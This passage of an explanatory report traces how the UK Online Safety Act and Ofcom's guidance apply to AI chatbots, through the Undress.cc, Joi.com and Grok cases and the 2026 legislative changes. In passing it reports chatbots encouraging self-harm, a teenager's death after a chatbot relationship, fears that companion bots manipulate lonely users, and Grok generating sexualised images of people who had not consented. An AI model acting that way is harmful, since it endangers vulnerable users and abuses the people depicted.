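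The second requirement is harder to meet. If a company trains a chatbot to be helpful and it encourages a user to cut herself, the company did not intend this in any ordinary sense, and may have spent a good deal of money trying to prevent it. For most serious offences, English law at the time also required prosecutors to prove that someone senior enough to represent the company had a guilty mind. Lord Allan had raised the problem of intent in May, and Woods and Antoniou wrote in June that it was "easy to imagine" difficulties with mental elements when content is automatically generated. Parkinson's description of publishers who directly control their material fits a company that uploads videos one by one, but not a company that learns what its chatbot wrote from a parent's complaint.

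Jurisdiction is also a practical obstacle. Parkinson wrote in the letter that the criminal law of England and Wales does not ordinarily extend to conduct abroad. The government had extended the self-harm offence to acts committed abroad, but only by individuals who habitually live in the UK. The companies behind the best-known chatbots are American. A prosecutor might argue that the encouragement took place in Britain, where the user read it, but that would be difficult to pursue against a company in California. The Bill's duties apply to foreign services with sufficient links to the UK, so Ofcom would not face the same difficulty if the chatbot were in scope.

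Since it was not a regulated service, Ofcom could do little. Kidron had asked about business disruption measures, the court orders that can cut off a service's payments or block access to it. Parkinson replied in the letter that Ofcom could seek these only for regulated services. He was confident that the Bill would capture "the vast majority of harmful online content", partly because search engines and social networks would reduce the traffic to harmful sites. Reducing traffic this way may well work for a blog that people find through a search, but it works badly for a chatbot, which people open directly as an app and which produces the harmful text only after they start talking to it.

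Parkinson ended the exchange with Finlay by promising to set out in writing, "I hope, more clearly", what was in scope. Clement-Jones asked him to copy other members into the letter. The letter could not change the exclusion, and little time remained to amend the Bill. UK Parliament lists the Bill as amended on Report under 19 July, two days after the exchange, and the Lords' amendments went to the Commons on 7 September. The bot test became law with the words "or other automated tool" added and the exclusion for bots the provider controls still in place.

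## How Ofcom applied the Act to chatbots and generative AI

On 8 November 2024, about a year after the Bill became law, Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). In it, Lindsey Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, reminded companies which of these products the Act covered. Two events had prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after forming a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The safety duties had not yet started, and companies had until mid-March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content.

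### Chatbots that users make for each other

Some platforms let users invent a character, describe its personality and add it to a library where strangers can talk to it. Ofcom held that such a platform is a user-to-user service, and that everything these "user chatbots" produce is user-generated content. This went beyond Parkinson's examples, which were bots on social networks and customer service bots. It was also the most important point in the letter, because it applied the Act to conversations that feel private, with one person typing to one character.

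Ofcom did not explain how it reached this conclusion from the wording of the Act. The bot test seems unlikely to support it, since a character runs on the platform's own model and the platform can delete the character. If that amounts to control, the character isn't a user. The rule on content that a person generates with an automated tool is probably a better basis. On that reading, the user who invented the character generates what it writes, and a stranger talking to the character is the other user who encounters that content.

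Someone who creates a chatbot character publishes it for others to use, and the platform hosts it. This is close to what Parliament had in mind when it regulated social networks. A platform could still reasonably object that the creator wrote only a few lines of description and had no idea what the character would later tell a stranger, and Ofcom's open letter doesn't bind a court.

Under Ofcom's reading, if an app offers one character written by the platform's staff and another written by a user, the user-generated content rules cover only the output of the user's character, even if both run on the same model.

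### Shared content, group chats and search

Ofcom followed Parkinson almost exactly on AI content that people post. Anything that users share on a user-to-user service counts as user-generated content, whether they made it there or brought it from elsewhere. Ofcom gave the example of deepfake fraud, which it regulates like any other fraud material.

Ofcom was more specific about chatbots with social features. A site or app is a user-to-user service if its chatbot lets users share the chatbot's output with each other, or if several people can talk to the chatbot at once in a group chat. This applies even if the chatbot is the whole product. A fairly small product decision, such as adding a way to share output with other users, can therefore bring a company's chatbot under the Act.

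The measures Ofcom then recommended suit posts better than conversations. They included a named person accountable for compliance, a well-staffed moderation team that takes down illegal posts swiftly, and an easy way to complain. Swift removal helps when a harmful image is spreading across a network, but it does much less for someone talking to a chatbot character, because they have read the message by the time anyone could remove it. The risk assessment matters more for chatbot services because it happens before the conversation.

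Parkinson had told peers that search services with AI features would have to meet the duties on search services. Ofcom went further and included stand-alone AI tools that fetch live results from more than one website or database, such as a tool that answers a health question using advice websites and patient forums. These tools are covered because the Act defines a search engine by what a person can search, regardless of whether the product looks like Google.

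This changed the answer for ChatGPT, which had no web search when a peer asked about it in February 2023. OpenAI gave paying users web browsing later that year, and launched a dedicated search feature about a week before Ofcom's letter. By then, whether ChatGPT was in scope depended on the feature in question. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that Ofcom had admitted chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, and that Ofcom official Mark Bunting described the approach as "case by case".

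In an update on 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) clarified that a chatbot can be in scope without everything it generates being in scope. The Part 3 duties cover AI content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how long a person can safely go without food and it looks up several health websites, the answer is probably search content and the search duties apply. If it answers from its trained model in a private chat, they don't apply, though the person asking may not notice the difference.

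The update was slightly imprecise about sharing. In the main text Ofcom put images in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but in a note it referred to content that users do share. An image that a user could share but has kept in a private chat meets only the first description. The Act's test is whether another user may encounter the content on the service, which doesn't obviously settle whether such an image is in scope.

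### The gap for one-to-one chatbots

The open letter listed the chatbots that were in scope but did not mention any that were out of scope, much as Parkinson's written answer had done in February 2023. Companies and campaigners had to work out for themselves which chatbots the Act did not cover.

Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that Molly Russell's family set up. In April 2025 he called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused", according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025). He complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties, and said it should help to close any loopholes in the Act.

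His criticism was fair, although part of the difficulty was that the honest answer was "some of them, some of the time". Ofcom gave that answer eight months later. In Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer dated 18 December, it stated that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

1. it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
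2. it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds; and
3. it cannot generate pornographic content.

This confirmed the gap that Lord Sarfraz, Baroness Harding and Lord Clement-Jones had pointed towards in 2023. None of the listed conditions concerns how dangerous the chatbot is. The same explainer referred to reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or take their own lives. A chatbot that did so could meet every condition.

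Part 5 exempts text, so the third condition is imprecise. Elsewhere in the explainer, Ofcom referred specifically to pornographic "images, video or audio".

Ofcom added that it could act only with the powers it had, and that any change was up to the government and Parliament. It was right, because the words about control and about other users are in the statute, and Ofcom cannot remove them through guidance.

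### Undress.cc and Joi.com

Ofcom applied the pornography rules in its completed case against an AI image tool. On 9 May 2025 it opened an investigation into Itai Tech Ltd, which ran a "nudification" site called Undress.cc. The company offered AI tools that edit a photograph so the person in it appears naked, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*.

The legal basis was section 81, the Part 5 age-check duty. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records a provisional finding in September and a final one in November. Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request in time. Ofcom (2025) said the larger fine took account of the company's decision to block British internet addresses soon after the investigation began. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom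 closed the case on 15 January 2026.

The case shows that Part 5 can be enforced against a generator, as the government said it could when it amended the Bill. It also shows how narrow Part 5's purpose is. Most people object to a nudification site because it makes nude images of women and girls without their consent, but Ofcom fined Itai Tech because children could access the site. With a proper age check, the site would have met its section 81 duty while still making those images.

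On the day that case closed, Ofcom opened another against Novi Ltd, which runs the companion chatbot service Joi.com. Ofcom (2026) estimated that the service, which offers AI characters, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom suspected that Novi had no effective age checks to keep children from pornography, and that it had not carried out and recorded a children's access assessment, in which a company works out whether children are likely to use its service.

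Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36, both in Part 3. Section 12 applies to user-to-user services, so Ofcom must think that Joi.com is one, though it has not said which feature makes it one. Under the reasoning in the open letter, a library of user-made characters would be enough. Ofcom lists the case as open and has announced no provisional decision.

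Even in the Joi.com case, the suspected breach concerns pornography and paperwork. Ofcom did not say it was investigating whether the site's characters manipulate lonely people or encourage them to hurt themselves, which is the more common worry about AI companions.

In the same announcement, Ofcom said it had told Snapchat that its assessment of illegal content risks was inadequate, and that Snapchat had rewritten the assessment under threat of formal action. Ofcom did not mention Snapchat's chatbot, which Harding had asked Parkinson about in July 2023.

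### Grok on X and Grok on its own

The most prominent case concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and at the start of 2026 people were using it to create and share "undressed" pictures of real people and sexualised pictures of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation. Three days later Ofcom reported that X said it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to make intimate images.

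X is a user-to-user service, so the case is based on the Part 3 duties. Ofcom set out to examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the worst of it, and removed it swiftly. Ofcom also planned to look at X's duties to children.

How Ofcom classifies the pictures remains unclear. If a user makes one with Grok and posts it, the picture is user-generated content and the bot test does not matter. But if a user publicly asks Grok for a picture and the Grok account posts it in reply, X could argue that the picture is X's own content because Grok is its own bot, or one that xAI runs on its behalf. Parkinson described this exclusion with his example of a customer service chatbot.

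Ofcom has at least two possible answers. It could say that the person who typed the request generated the picture, using Grok as a tool. Or it could rely on a duty that doesn't depend on who posted what, which seems safer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists among the Part 3 duties managing the risk that people will use the service to commit priority offences, such as sharing intimate images without consent. Ofcom does not take a position on the case page, but X would have good reason to raise the point in reply to a provisional finding.

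In February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, though only under specific conditions and not in the way that had prompted the case. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the children's duties without making findings on them.

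The investigation into illegal content continues. As of that October update, Ofcom had made no finding against X and aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Grok had kept generating sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

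xAI also provides Grok as a service separate from X. Ofcom considered investigating xAI too, but announced on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service, "because of the way the Act relates to chatbots". It was still considering whether xAI had broken the age-check rules for pornography, so Digital Policy Alert's summary that Ofcom had found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction is too broad.

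The gap meant that Ofcom could pursue a social network where an illegal picture might spread, but not a service where a user made the same picture alone, even if the same company's model produced both.

Parkinson had argued in July 2023 that the criminal law was the right mechanism for illegal content from a provider, and other laws did apply in part. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, covering how they developed and deployed Grok. From 6 February it also became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. But that offence is aimed mainly at the person making the request, and does not require a chatbot company to assess beforehand whether its product will comply with such a request.

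### Parliament returns to the question

In November 2025 ministers faced a complaint in the Commons that they and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence about whether the Act covered generative AI. The complaint was unsurprising after Parkinson's answers and Ofcom's letter, because the Act could cover some uses of AI but not a particular chatbot. On 3 December the technology secretary told a Commons committee that the government would look at how chatbots should be regulated.

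After Grok made the matter urgent, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised on 16 February 2026 to bring chatbots under the Act and warned that "no platform gets a free pass". City AM headlined its report "Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act", though he had only announced a plan to close it. The press had made much the same mistake with Parkinson's written answer three years earlier.

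The government used the Crime and Policing Bill, a large bill already before the Lords. Baroness Kidron, who drafted the rejected Amendment 125 in 2023, had also raised the gap when the Lords debated that bill. Viscount Colville of Culross, a fellow crossbencher who signed her amendments, thanked her for finding an issue he had missed and that he feared "the regulator might have missed as well" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

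On 18 March the Lords approved an amendment to make supplying an unsafe chatbot a crime. It would have made companies answerable for what people did with their chatbots in private, even with no other user present. The difficulty was deciding how unsafe a chatbot must be before its maker becomes a criminal, which RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) examines. In June, after the Bill had become law, the law firm still described the measure as a proposal and saw "no immediate risk" to developers.

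The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, another law firm's guide, lists new offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which apply to both companies and individuals. These offences address much of what Harding asked in May 2023 about people who produce abuse material at scale. They also address the main objection to sites like Undress.cc, which an age check leaves unresolved. Platforms must also remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report.

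For chatbots in general, Parliament gave ministers a power instead of writing the duties itself. On the day, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal content rules. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that ministers can amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which does not need a new Act. The firm expected them to use powers from both the Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on the same day. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the second Act as a compromise, after the government resisted an immediate ban on social media for under-16s.

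There is a reasonable case for this approach, because ministers can define "chatbot" after consulting people who build them and change the definition when the products change. Parkinson had hoped technology-neutral drafting would make such changes unnecessary. The drawbacks are delay and less chance for Parliament to argue over the wording. The illegal content rules would also leave out the legal but harmful material that peers had worried about in 2023, unless ministers extended the children's duties as well.

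Ofcom has been doing the kind of research that Parkinson promised peers. On 24 November 2026 it published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on how people in the UK use AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. Ofcom can study products it has no power to regulate, but a discussion paper puts no duties on their makers.

The new powers to make regulations do not change a stand-alone chatbot's duties until ministers use them, so its position in December 2026 depends on whether such regulations are in force. If they are not, a chatbot that meets Ofcom's three conditions still has no safety duties under the Online Safety Act, even if most of its users are children. The conditions are that it talks to one person at a time, does not search and cannot make pornography.
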